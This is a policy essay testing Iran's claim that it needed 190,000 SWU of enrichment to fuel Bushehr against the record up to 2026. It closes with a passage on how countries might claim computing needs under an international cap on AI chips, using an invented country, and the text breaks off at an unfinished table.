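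The Tehran reactor is also a poor place to test fuel for Bushehr. At full power it produces 5 megawatts of heat. Bushehr produces 3,000 megawatts from 163 assemblies, so an average assembly gives off about 18 megawatts, more than three times the output of the whole Tehran reactor. Iran could irradiate pellets or short rods in the Tehran reactor and learn something about the material, but it could not show that a full-length assembly would survive several years in Bushehr. The Tehran reactor's open pool also does not reproduce Bushehr's pressure unless the sample sits in a special pressurised loop.

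Iran's success with the Tehran reactor's fuel is stronger evidence of its engineers' general ability than of their ability to make fuel for Bushehr. A year before the dispute over the 190,000 SWU, Arms Control Wonk (2013) predicted that Iranian technicians would solve the remaining problems with the Tehran fuel on their own. But a fuel failure in a small research reactor does far less damage than one in a power station, and Iran had no foreign manufacturer's warranty to lose at Tehran.

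Hibbs's argument is weaker in the emergency Iran claimed to be preparing for. If Russia had cut Iran off completely, Iran would have had no warranty left to protect and might have accepted fuel that Rosatom would never approve. But it would also have lost the Russian staff at Bushehr. In 2012 a senior Russian official said there was "not a single Iranian operator" at the plant, and in early 2014 about 270 employees of a Rosatom affiliate were insured to work in Iran. Iranians had trained to replace them, but would still have needed spare parts and technical support.

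An Iranian enrichment plant would have been most useful if Russia had refused to enrich uranium for Bushehr but was still willing to make Iran's enriched uranium into fuel. That was unlikely, because Russia had plenty of enrichment capacity and wanted the business. If Russia had refused to do either, Iran would have needed a working fuel factory before it had any use for 190,000 SWU.

### Making the fuel together

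Iranian officials knew this and kept asking Russia for a share of the work. Salehi proposed a consortium that would make fuel under Russian licence, partly in Russia and partly in Iran. A Rosatom official replied that the two countries had discussed assembling fuel rods in Iran, but enrichment would take place in Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Iran proposes to produce nuclear fuel with Russia*.

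There is a precedent in China, where a factory at Yibin has made fuel for Russian-designed reactors under licence since 2010. The factory uses Russian components, according to World Nuclear News' *First VVER-1200 fuel delivered to China for Tianwan 7*. Russia was therefore willing to share fabrication with a large customer, but this did not make China independent of Russian supply.

In November 2014, four months after Khamenei's speech, Iran and Russia agreed on up to eight more reactors. Russia would supply their fuel "throughout the entire lifecycle" and take back the spent fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia to build eight more reactors in Iran* (2014). The two countries would also study making fuel components in Iran. Rosatom (2014) said that assembling fuel there would be economic once all eight new reactors were connected to the grid, which was decades away at the pace of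 Bushehr-1.

Iran was arguing in Vienna that it could not depend on Russia to fuel one reactor while agreeing in Moscow to depend on it for eight. The positions are less contradictory than they look, because Russia was unlikely to sell the reactors without the fuel, and Iran had few other sellers. Salehi had also said in July that Iran did not want to do all its enrichment at home, only to let suppliers know that it could make fuel if they refused. But a plant meant mainly to discourage suppliers from withholding fuel does not obviously need enough capacity to replace them entirely.

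That autumn the negotiators were discussing an exchange like the one Hibbs had proposed, in which Russia would make Iran's low-enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Anton Khlopkov, who directs a research centre in Moscow, told the news agency IPS that Russia would lose the profit on its own enrichment and that Iranian uranium was much more expensive than Russia's. He did not rule out a partnership if Iran paid for the losses. The exchange would have given Iran a use for its enrichment and some practice as a supplier, but Iran would still have depended on Russia for every fuel assembly.

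### Reserves, guarantees and a shared plant

The simplest protection against an interruption in supply is a stock of finished fuel. Einhorn had suggested storing several reloads in Iran, and in June 2017 TVEL signed a contract to deliver reserve fuel for Bushehr later that year, according to NTI's *Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant (BNPP)*. Finished Russian assemblies don't require Iranian fabrication or a new licence, and they keep the reactor running from the first day of a cut-off.

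Salehi thought Iran needed eight years to build up its enrichment capacity. To last that long, a fuel reserve would have had to hold eight annual reloads, or about 430 assemblies. A smaller reserve might have been enough if Iran could expect to find another supplier or mend relations with Russia within a few years.

The powers might have objected too, because such a reserve would contain a lot of low-enriched uranium. The United States had already rejected plans that left Iran with large quantities of oxide powder, arguing that Iran could turn it back into gas. Finished fuel is harder to misuse, since Iran would first have to cut open thousands of sealed rods while inspectors watched. The 2015 agreement reflected this distinction by excluding Russian fuel from the limit on Iran's stocks.

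The Arms Control Association describes efforts to set up fuel banks and credible guarantees for countries without enrichment plants, with the IAEA's approval as the only condition. These would help a country whose supplier went bankrupt or quarrelled with it over something unrelated to its nuclear programme. But Iran was most afraid of losing its fuel because of a dispute over that programme, as had happened in 2003, and in such a dispute the IAEA might well withhold approval. The powers would not have wanted to give up that condition. Even with access to a bank of enriched uranium, Iran would also need a manufacturer to promise to make the fuel assemblies.

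Iran has repeatedly shown interest in a shared enrichment plant. In May 2004 it proposed a consortium with Russia and European countries, according to Ter-Oganov. Iran also seemed willing to accept the regional consortium discussed in 2025, as long as it could keep enriching at home while the partners set up the consortium.

If a plant shared with foreign partners were outside Iran, the host government could block deliveries, as France did in 1991. If it were in Iran, the Iranian government could seize it and would then be as able to make bomb material as with a plant of its own. The partners' involvement would make a seizure more conspicuous and its consequences for Iran more serious. But if the plant were big enough to fuel Bushehr, other governments would have only days or weeks to respond, according to the breakout figures.

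A compromise could put the plant abroad and keep a reserve of finished fuel in Iran, so that the host country could not shut down Bushehr at short notice. Iran's refusal to stop enriching in the meantime was understandable after Eurodif, but it removed most of the plan's appeal for Washington, which wanted the shared plant to replace Iran's own. In 2014 South Korea, which had about two dozen reactors, was considering a stake in a foreign enrichment plant instead of building its own, as Hibbs noted. It could safely do so because it had friendly suppliers to choose from.

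The wars of 2025 and 2026 added a danger that neither side had given much weight in 2014. American strikes stopped Iran's own enrichment in June 2025. After the attacks that began in February 2026, Rosatom evacuated most of its staff from Bushehr. When the first five returned, only 25 Russian specialists were at the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant*. In wartime, finished assemblies stored at the reactor are a more secure supply than fuel still to come from Russia, and probably more secure than fuel still to come from Natanz.

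## Whether the projected need arrived: 2016 to 2026

Khamenei and Salehi both said Iran would need 190,000 SWU in the future, so their claim can be checked as a forecast. Salehi expected the need to arise around 2022, when Russia's contract to fuel Bushehr-1 ended. He also expected Iran to be mass-producing 24-SWU centrifuges by about 2018 and to have 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power by about 2034. At the end of 2026, Iran still had only one power reactor, there was no sign that the reactor had ever run on Iranian-enriched uranium, and no enrichment plant in the country was known to be working.

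### The reactors

The table uses World Nuclear Association data to show the status of each power reactor that Iran has built, started or announced. The last column is based on the November 2014 protocol, in which Russia committed to fuel every reactor it built.

| Reactor | Megawatts | Progress | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushehr-1 | 915 | Running since 2011 | Russian |
| Bushehr-2 | 1,057 | First concrete in November 2019 | Russian |
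| Bushehr-3 | 1,057 | Excavation under way in January 2021 | Russian |
| Darkhovin | 360 | Site works from October 2023 | Presumably Iranian |
| Hormoz, four units | 5,000 | AEOI announced a start in February 2024 | Not stated |
| Makran coast, two units | 200 | Announced in 2015 as a Chinese project | Not stated |

Even if Iran finished all of these, it would have about 8,600 megawatts, less than half its target.

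Bushehr-2 and -3 are the only large additions with a known design and a builder. Work at the site was due to start by March 2016, but the AEOI asked for a delay because the two sides had not agreed on earthquake standards. When the AEOI laid a foundation stone that September, it said the two reactors would take ten years and cost $10 billion. Salehi said in June 2018 that the project would go ahead even if the nuclear agreement collapsed, and workers poured the first concrete after the American withdrawal. The World Nuclear Association lists 2028 for Bushehr-2, which looks doubtful now that Rosatom has had to evacuate most of its staff from the site.

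The other projects are less certain. The AEOI announced in December 2022 that construction had begun at Darkhovin, but ten months later it held a ceremony to mark the start of site development. It put the cost of the Hormoz plant at $15 billion without naming a reactor design.

Even if Russia had finished Bushehr-2 and -3 on time, they would not have added to Iran's need to enrich, because they would have come with Russian fuel. Darkhovin is the only reactor in the table that clearly would have added to that need. Einhorn estimated that it would require 35,000 IR-1s, which amounts to about 28,000 to 35,000 SWU a year. By 2025 Iran had more enrichment capacity than that in operation, but no reactor at Darkhovin to use it.

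Bushehr-1 existed and needed fuel, though in some years less than expected. In 2021 Iran generated 3.1 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity, about half the reactor's usual output and 1 percent of the country's total. That December, as the first fuel contract was running out, the AEOI still only hoped to load Iranian fuel. In May 2025 Iran held 5.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to between 2 and 5 percent. One refuelling takes 54 assemblies containing about 23 tonnes of uranium, so the whole stock would have filled 13 assemblies, if Iran had been able to make them.

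Salehi called 190,000 SWU a real need and tied it to the end of a contract, but the need did not arise when the contract ended. Iranian officials could fairly reply that they wanted insurance, and that a decade without a cut-off doesn't prove insurance unnecessary. Salehi, however, had described a definite need rather than a possible risk.

Iran's prospects did improve in one respect, its uranium resources. Salehi said in 2018 that new discoveries had moved the country from poor to middling. The 2022 edition of the Red Book, as the World Nuclear Association reports it, gives about 8,400 tonnes of recoverable uranium, roughly half of it inferred. Heinonen had based his analysis on 1,000 tonnes at two sites. At 160 tonnes a year, the larger amount would last Bushehr-1 about fifty years, so the argument that Iran lacks the ore to fuel even one reactor is weaker than it was in 2014. But Iran's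 planned uranium output still falls well short of the reactor's needs, and in 2017 the AEOI proposed to buy 950 tonnes from Kazakhstan.

### Khamenei's order of June 2018

In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement. On 4 June Khamenei told the AEOI to "make the necessary arrangements to reach 190,000 SWU" within the framework of the agreement, according to the translation in Iran Watch's *Supreme Leader* (2018). Al-Monitor (2018) quotes him as saying in the same speech that Iran "will certainly need" its nuclear activities "in the future". He mentions no reactor or fuel contract in either account.

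The AEOI's spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, described the first steps the next day. Iran would produce more uranium hexafluoride and set up a factory for rotors, the cylinders that spin inside centrifuges. According to Tasnim News Agency's *Iran to Boost Uranium Enrichment Capacity Following Leader's Order*, he also said that under the 2015 agreement Iran was to reach at least 190,000 SWU by the end of the fifteenth year (January 2031). Neither the agreement nor the leaked enrichment plan contains such a figure. The date for reaching 190,000 SWU was now about nine years later than it had been in 2014, although the end date of the Russian contract, the original reason for it, had not changed.

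Salehi gave a much faster timetable. On 5 June he said that Iran could reach 190,000 SWU in at most two years if it left the agreement, according to Shabtab News. Two days later IRNA reported him as saying that Iran could do so in ten months and already had the infrastructure for a million SWU in the long term. He added that this did not mean Iran was starting to make the advanced centrifuges for industrial use that both targets required.

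According to the Middle East Institute's summary of his television appearance, he based the million SWU on 48,000 centrifuges at Natanz, or about 21 SWU each, so he was still assuming a machine like the one he had described in 2014. He also said that the AEOI had never trusted Washington and had never stopped working to expand its capacity. Bayat, a nuclear scientist interviewed by Radio Farda, said the figure of 190,000 was not new and had not been feasible at the time.

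### Capacity up to June 2025

Iran kept within the agreement's limit of 5,060 working IR-1s for more than a year after the order. It began enriching at other sites in November 2019 and announced in January 2020 that it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges. That April, an AEOI spokesman said the target was now 250,000 SWU and would eventually be a million, and that Iran could make 60 advanced centrifuges a day.

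Albright and Burkhard, in *A Technical and Policy Note on Iran's Recent Uranium Enrichment Capacity Claims*, estimated Iran's actual capacity at about 7,500 SWU and called the target a bluff. They doubted that Iran could get enough carbon fibre for the rotors under sanctions, and noted that a fifth or more of its IR-1s and IR-2ms failed every year.

Later estimates come mostly from the Institute for Science and International Security and Iran Watch. The institute's 2024 publication covers May 2024, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) covers February 2025, and *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) covers May 2025. The installed totals for 2021 and May 2025 were calculated from the machine counts and outputs that Iran Watch published after the strikes, with the IR-1s added.

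| Date | Enriching, SWU a year | Installed, SWU a year | Enriching as a share of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 7,100 | 19,000 to 24,000 | 4 percent |
| 2016 to mid-2019 | At most 5,060 | | 3 percent |
| November 2019 | 6,200 | | 3 percent |
| Early 2020 | 7,500 | | 4 percent |
| February 2021 | | About 11,000, some still being installed | |
| May 2024 | 19,000 | | 10 percent |
| February 2025 | 43,800 | 58,800 | 23 percent |
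| May 2025 | 47,200 | About 73,000 | 25 percent |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Iran Watch rates the IR-6 at 6.6 SWU a year, while Albright and colleagues rate it at 5, so the last installed total would be lower by their method. The operating figure for May 2025 also leaves out the pilot plant at Natanz.

Iran never ran more than about a quarter of the capacity it had said it would need by 2022. Bushehr-1 probably needed 100,000 to 125,000 SWU in 2014, and the machines installed by 2025 could have covered more than half of that. The sceptics of 2020 were right to doubt the target but underestimated the programme's growth, which was more than sixfold in five years.

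Iran's enrichment capacity grew mainly because it installed large numbers of middling centrifuges. Between February 2021 and May 2025 Iran must have made at least 13,300 advanced centrifuges to equip its declared plants, or about nine a day instead of sixty. The IR-8, which Iranian officials had claimed would have a capacity of 24 SWU, never went into production. In February 2025 Iran was testing a single one, about seven years after Salehi had expected to mass-produce such a machine. Iran had about 3,300 IR-6s, the best centrifuge it could make in quantity, and a plant of 190,000 SWU would have needed 29,000 to 38,000 of them.

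### What Iran enriched

Iran's first step beyond the agreement's enrichment limits suited a fuel programme. In July 2019 it raised enrichment from 3.67 percent to as much as 4.5 percent, a normal level for power reactor fuel. It began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. By an IAEA yardstick, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*).

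Comparing Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium with the rest of its stockpile by weight is misleading, because the rest included several tonnes of less enriched uranium. In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, Goldston instead calculated that Iran had used about 55,330 SWU to produce the 60 percent material and 54,540 to produce everything else. Slightly more than half the work had therefore gone into uranium that no Iranian power reactor could use. Enriching all of the 60 percent material to 90 percent would have required only another 564 SWU, which the centrifuges running in May 2025 could in theory have done in under five days.

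Goldston's two figures add up to about 110,000 SWU, close to the work in one year's fuel for Bushehr-1. Iran's entire stockpile, accumulated over years, therefore took roughly as much enrichment work as one refuelling, and Iran had put half of that work into a different product.

Albright and colleagues found that Iran had not given priority to accumulating uranium enriched to 2 to 5 percent, and had used much of what it made as feed for 60 percent uranium. They thought this "at odds with" Iran's stated aim of making power-reactor fuel. Iran's stock of fuel-grade uranium did, however, grow from 2.6 to 5.5 tonnes between October 2024 and May 2025. Output of 60 percent uranium also rose, about sevenfold at Fordow, after Iran began feeding the cascades there with 20 percent uranium in December 2024.

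Iran declared a civilian use for some of the highly enriched uranium. It moved a large part of the stock to a fuel plant at Isfahan, where it said it would make targets for the Tehran reactor. Irradiating such targets produces medical isotopes. But in February 2025, all but about 2 of the roughly 277 kilograms were in the form of hexafluoride gas. The IAEA noted that no other state without nuclear weapons was producing and accumulating highly enriched uranium.

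### The strikes and the state of the plants in late 2026

Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants in twelve days of bombing in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 centrifuges, along with Iran's ability to make new ones and to produce uranium hexafluoride. For the first time in over fifteen years, the institute gave no estimate of breakout time, because any number would have been speculation.

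Iran Watch was less certain that the machines were unusable. Many of the centrifuges that were spinning probably broke when the power failed or the halls shook, but nearly 4,000 advanced machines were installed but idle, and some may be salvageable. If all of these idle machines survived, they could do about 17,500 SWU a year. That is a small fraction of what Bushehr-1 needs, but more than twice what Iran was running in 2014. Iran may also have centrifuges in storage, because inspectors had been unable to monitor production since early 2021. If it made just a tenth more centrifuges than it installed after that, it would have another 1,300.

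The second war began on 28 February 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* that the United States and Israel again hit several key nuclear sites.

Nobody outside Iran has been able to check what is left. The IAEA had access to all the declared sites until the bombing started in 2025. A year later it had no information on the enriched uranium and described itself as "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). That month the agency's head said inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). In early November, lack of access was still one of the main obstacles in the talks, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs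 Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent is believed to be underground at Isfahan.

A fourth enrichment plant, which Iran told the IAEA before the strikes that it would open at Isfahan, adds to the uncertainty. The institute thought the plant was inside the mountain there and probably had no centrifuges yet. On 13 November, The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran's enrichment capacity at the end of 2026 could be anywhere from zero to several thousand SWU, and there is no good basis for a narrower estimate.

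### What the decade says about Iran's intentions

The missing reactors are poor evidence that Iran was insincere in 2014. Sanctions made it harder to pay for reactors and attract suppliers, the 2015 agreement limited its centrifuges, and war later destroyed them. A government that really wanted 190,000 SWU of enrichment capacity could also have ended up without the reactors or the centrifuges. How far Iran enriched its uranium is better evidence, because sanctions did not force it to enrich to 60 percent when it could have stopped at 4 percent.

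Iran's explanation is that the other side broke the agreement first. Khamenei said in 2018 that Iran would not put up with sanctions and nuclear limits at the same time. In May 2025 the government accused the IAEA of ignoring the American withdrawal and repeated that Iran had a right to enrich for peaceful purposes, according to Fortune (2025). The order of events supports Iran's claim about who broke the agreement first. Iran waited more than a year after the withdrawal before exceeding the limits, and then did so in steps.

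But a broken agreement explains only why Iran felt free to enrich further, and leaves open what it wanted the product for. If Iran made the 60 percent uranium to put pressure on the West, it did not make it for reactor fuel. In March 2026 Araghchi said that Iran had offered to dilute the uranium and called this "a big concession", which suggests that the uranium's main value to Iran was in bargaining. Goldston agreed that the offer was worth a great deal, given how much work Iran had put into the stock.

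Albright and Burkhard argued in 2020 that a huge civilian target was useful to Iran even if it never came close to meeting it, because the target gave officials a reason to build centrifuges that could also shorten the path to a bomb. They thought that less than a tenth of 250,000 SWU might be enough for that purpose, and Iran passed that level by early 2025. Their argument accurately describes the programme's effect, but it does not establish that Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. However, Lincy and Milhollin note that in mid-2024 American intelligence agencies dropped their long-standing statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, though they did not say that it was.

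Khamenei sometimes defended enrichment for reasons that had little to do with fuel needs. In a speech on the anniversary of Ayatollah Khomeini's death, he called the nuclear issue "a symbol of independence" and said that a hundred power plants would be worthless without enrichment, according to NIAC's *Who are you to decide whether Iran should enrich uranium or not?*. On this view, Iran should enrich regardless of how many reactors it has or how willing Russia is to supply them.

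A stockpile of 60 percent uranium is equally useful for pressure, prestige and a weapons option, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. It also cannot show what Khamenei meant in 2014, since Iran's purposes may have changed after the American withdrawal. The years when the agreement was working are better evidence of that. The AEOI signed its deal with TVEL for a newer type of fuel in April 2018, while the United States was still in the agreement and only two months before Khamenei's order. The officials who ran the reactor were evidently not planning to depend on 190,000 SWU any time soon.

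## Claims of computing need under a cap on AI

Iran's claim concerned an existing reactor that used a known number of fuel assemblies. If states agreed to cap computing power for artificial intelligence, governments could make similar claims on behalf of hospitals, companies and ministries, whose needs would be much harder to calculate. The chips that train a new AI model can also run an existing one for users (inference), much as the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

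### What current proposals limit

One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until it can be built safely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as an example of what states could sign. In the full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. They propose three main limits:

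- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

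None of these restricts the number of chips a state may hold. Owners could keep running existing models for any number of patients or customers, as long as inspectors could confirm that they were not training forbidden ones. The exceptions depend on purpose, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities it considered safe.

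A clause on chip production comes closest to the "practical needs" of the Iranian talks. The treaty's governing council, at first only the United States and China, could limit the world's annual output of AI chips to allow "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". The clause has no rule for dividing that expansion among countries. If chips were scarce, each government would have reason to argue that its hospitals and firms needed more.

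Other plans also regulate what people do with chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies shift computing from research on more capable models to other work, such as serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. *AI 2040*, a longer-term plan from the same group, the AI Futures Project, describes an American-Chinese deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public so that governments can enforce limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting a state import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its regulation of AI, so a well-regulated state would qualify even if it had no use for the chips.

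### Chip ceilings by country

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a short-lived system for allocating advanced chips by country. The rule let 18 close allies buy as many as they liked and kept tight restrictions on China and other countries of concern. Every other country had a default ceiling of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An H100 scores 15,824, so the ceiling was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country.

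India and Malta had the same default ceiling, although India has more than two thousand times as many people. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the ceiling would leave enough technology to serve foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses, but gave no calculation of how many chips they needed.

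A country or company could get more in several ways:

| Route | Allowance, in advanced chips | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 50,000 per country | None beyond the usual licence |
| Agreement with Washington | 100,000 per country | Aligning export controls, clean energy and technology security with the United States |
| Approved national operator | 320,000 over two years | Meeting security standards |
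| Small order | About 1,700 | No licence, and no effect on the country's ceiling |

The small-order exemption came closest to recognising need. The White House said that it covered the great majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations with clearly harmless purposes. The text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sets the limit at 26.9 million units of processing performance per buyer per year, regardless of how many chips the buyer needs. Larger allowances went to buyers that Washington trusted, and a government could not get a higher ceiling by proving a real shortage.

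The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying with most of it, and then negotiated with buyers individually. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates centred on large AI infrastructure and combined Gulf money and ambitions with American technology. By April 2026 the administration was preparing a set of AI export packages to promote abroad. A notice in the Federal Register allowed groups of companies to apply to offer a package without naming a foreign buyer, so the government could endorse a package before any buyer had stated a need.

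The diffusion rule still took end use into account. The White House wanted to stop countries of concern from training advanced AI on American chips sold abroad, while letting them use such chips for ordinary work in telecommunications or banking. Like MIRI's draft, the rule distinguished between uses of computing without deciding how much computing a country should have for permitted uses.

### An invented claim

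Several writers on AI have drawn on the Iranian case, but to discuss verification and breakout rather than practical needs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes it in a study of the IAEA's powers. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* uses it to argue that good inspectors cannot prevent a crisis on their own. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes the 2015 agreement as a model for an AI pause. Applying the dispute over needs to computing is therefore an inference.

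Suppose that a treaty caps each country's chips, and that an imaginary country, Maravia, asks for more. It has 200,000 hospital staff, 800,000 officials and 4 million employees of private firms who use AI. Each of these 5 million people has a model process 100,000 tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text. The number of chips Maravia needs is then:

chips = users × tokens per user × FLOP per token / FLOP per chip

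where the tokens and the chip's FLOP are both per day.

A model takes roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter (a number learned in training) that it uses. If Maravia's model uses 100 billion parameters, the country needs 10²³ FLOP a day. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion FLOP a second. At a quarter of that speed, it does about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so Maravia needs about 4,700 chips.

Maravia's government expects to have twice as many users in a few years and expects them to rely on AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and might process a million tokens a day for each person. Its engineers could choose a smaller model and use the chips more efficiently. The table shows how much these factors change the amount of computing Maravia needs.

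| Demand | 100 billion parameters, chips at 25 percent of rated speed | 50 billion parameters, chips at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Present: 5 million users, 100,000 tokens a day each | 4,700 chips | 1,200 chips |
| Projected: 10 million users, 1 million tokens a day each | 94,000 chips | 23,000 chips |

All these inputs are invented, but none is absurd, and the highest answer is 80 times the lowest. The estimates for Bushehr ranged from about 100,000 to 190,000 SWU, a factor of less than two. A reactor's fuel demand can be calculated from its known heat output, and its operators have no use for extra fuel beyond a reserve. Demand for computing has no such ceiling, because even though a hospital takes a limited number of scans, it can have a model read each one once or twenty times, and the twentieth reading might still catch something that the others missed.

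Demand also changes with price and software. If better software halves the computing needed for each answer, Maravia could return half its chips, but its hospitals would more likely ask twice as many questions. Larsen and Dean's plan relies on this flexibility. In their illustration, a company spends 19 percent of its computing on customers before the shift and 51 percent afterwards, so it must find customers for more than twice as much computing as before. Finding them would be a success under their plan, but a treaty body would have trouble establishing how much computing a country needed, because the amount would rise with supply.

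### Present or projected need

If the treaty body counted only present need, it would allow Maravia 4,700 chips at most. Maravia could object, as Iran did, that it must prepare before the need arrives. This argument is weaker for chips than for centrifuges. Iran would have taken years to build an enrichment plant to fuel Bushehr, whereas Maravia could buy finished chips. Scher and colleagues also estimate that chips remain useful for only a few years, so chips bought today for a need eight years away would probably be obsolete before anyone used them.

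Buildings and power connections take longer. The treaty body could let Maravia build a data centre for 94,000 chips, hold only 4,700 at first, and receive more as its use grew. This resembles the Princeton group's proposal to let Iran make centrifuge parts and keep them in supervised storage, but it is safer, because an empty data centre cannot train anything. Maravia would still have to trust that someone would sell it the chips later. If the treaty also limited world production, Maravia might be unable to buy them, and it might reasonably ask for a guaranteed share of future output.

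The body would also have to revise its figures often. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a draft by Miotti and Wasil in which member states would meet at least once a year to reconsider the training limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, Maravia could train steadily more capable models without buying any more chips. The number of chips it was allowed could therefore become too high for security while its own users were asking for more.

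### Whether rented computing counts

Maravia's doctors do not need chips in Maravia, because they can send questions to a data centre abroad and get answers in seconds. The six powers argued that, with Russian fuel, Iran had almost no need to enrich uranium. By the same reasoning, a country with a good internet connection and a willing foreign supplier needs no AI chips.

MIRI's draft partly accepts this. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger monitored data centres and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. Countries outside the treaty could also rent monitored chips, although members could cut off their access if necessary.

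That last possibility gives Maravia a stronger complaint than Iran had about fuel. Bushehr can run for most of a year on the fuel in its core, and for longer on reloads stored at the site. Computing can't be stored, so if a foreign government ordered its companies to stop serving Maravia, the hospitals would lose their AI tools that day. Maravia could keep a copy of a model but would need chips to run it. It might also object to sending patient records and government files abroad.

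A reasonable compromise would be for Maravia to keep enough chips at home for essential services and rent the rest. Hospital staff and officials make up a fifth of its users, so by the higher estimate of present need they require about 940 chips. That is well under the 1,700 that the diffusion rule let a single buyer order without a licence. This reserve would protect those services, though Maravia's firms would still depend on foreign suppliers.

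Foreign companies might also put chips inside Maravia. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published by BIS, the American export-control agency, states that chips owned by approved operators would not count against the host country's ceiling. Companies with the highest level of approval could place up to 7 percent of their worldwide capacity in other countries, which the White House thought would probably mean hundreds of thousands of chips. Washington was relying on the owners to control how the chips were used, but the host government could still seize them, just as Iran could have seized a multinational enrichment plant on its soil.

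The number of chips in a country would also be a poor measure of its needs. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that cloud companies tend to build where electricity is cheap, obstacles are few and governments offer financial incentives. Maravia might host 50,000 chips that mostly served foreigners, or it might host none even though its people used AI all day. The treaty body would have to count users by location, which companies might not want to disclose.

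### Who checks the calculation

Anyone can check the multiplication in Maravia's claim, so the dispute would be over the inputs, some of which Maravia chooses. Just as Iran could raise its need for separative work by leaving less uranium-235 in the waste, Maravia could raise its need for chips by using a larger model than its doctors required or by running its chips inefficiently. An assessor could prevent this by setting a standard amount of computing per user, but would then in effect be telling hospitals which models to use.

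Records of actual use would help in assessing a claim of need. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computing they use for research, safety work and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. If Maravia's operators did the same, an assessor could see whether its chips were in use or idle. In MIRI's draft, the technical body could also rerun some of the declared work to check that the declarations were accurate.

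These methods have two weaknesses as tests of need. An operator who wants a larger allowance can keep chips busy with pointless work, and an auditor may find it hard to call a hospital's twentieth reading of the same scan pointless. Past use also cannot settle a claim about future need, which was the difficult part of Iran's case.

Who assesses a country's needs would matter as much as the method. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, including its exceptions for medical and other civilian uses. Maravia would be asking the two leading AI powers to judge its needs, much as Iran had to persuade six governments, five of which had nuclear weapons. The United States would also gain as a seller from a high estimate of Maravia's needs, as Russia gained from supplying Bushehr, although as a guarantor of the treaty it would want a low one.

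An independent agency would be more credible to Maravia. Brundage thinks it would need real expertise and a reputation for neutrality, and would still miss some facts. It could probably keep track of the world's ten largest data centres, but tracking the largest thousand would be much harder. Technical expertise also cannot settle how much risk to accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes this point about the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, where the competing American and Soviet numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could tolerate. Einhorn had said much the same about Iran's breakout time.

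### From hospital service to a forbidden training run

For Maravia, need and breakout conflict from the start, whereas for Iran they conflicted only once the parties counted a power reactor. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using faster, less precise arithmetic at half their rated speed, would need two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP. Larger clusters would take proportionally less time. The last column of the table uses a limit a hundred times higher, in case a treaty were more permissive.

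| H100s | Where the number comes from | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
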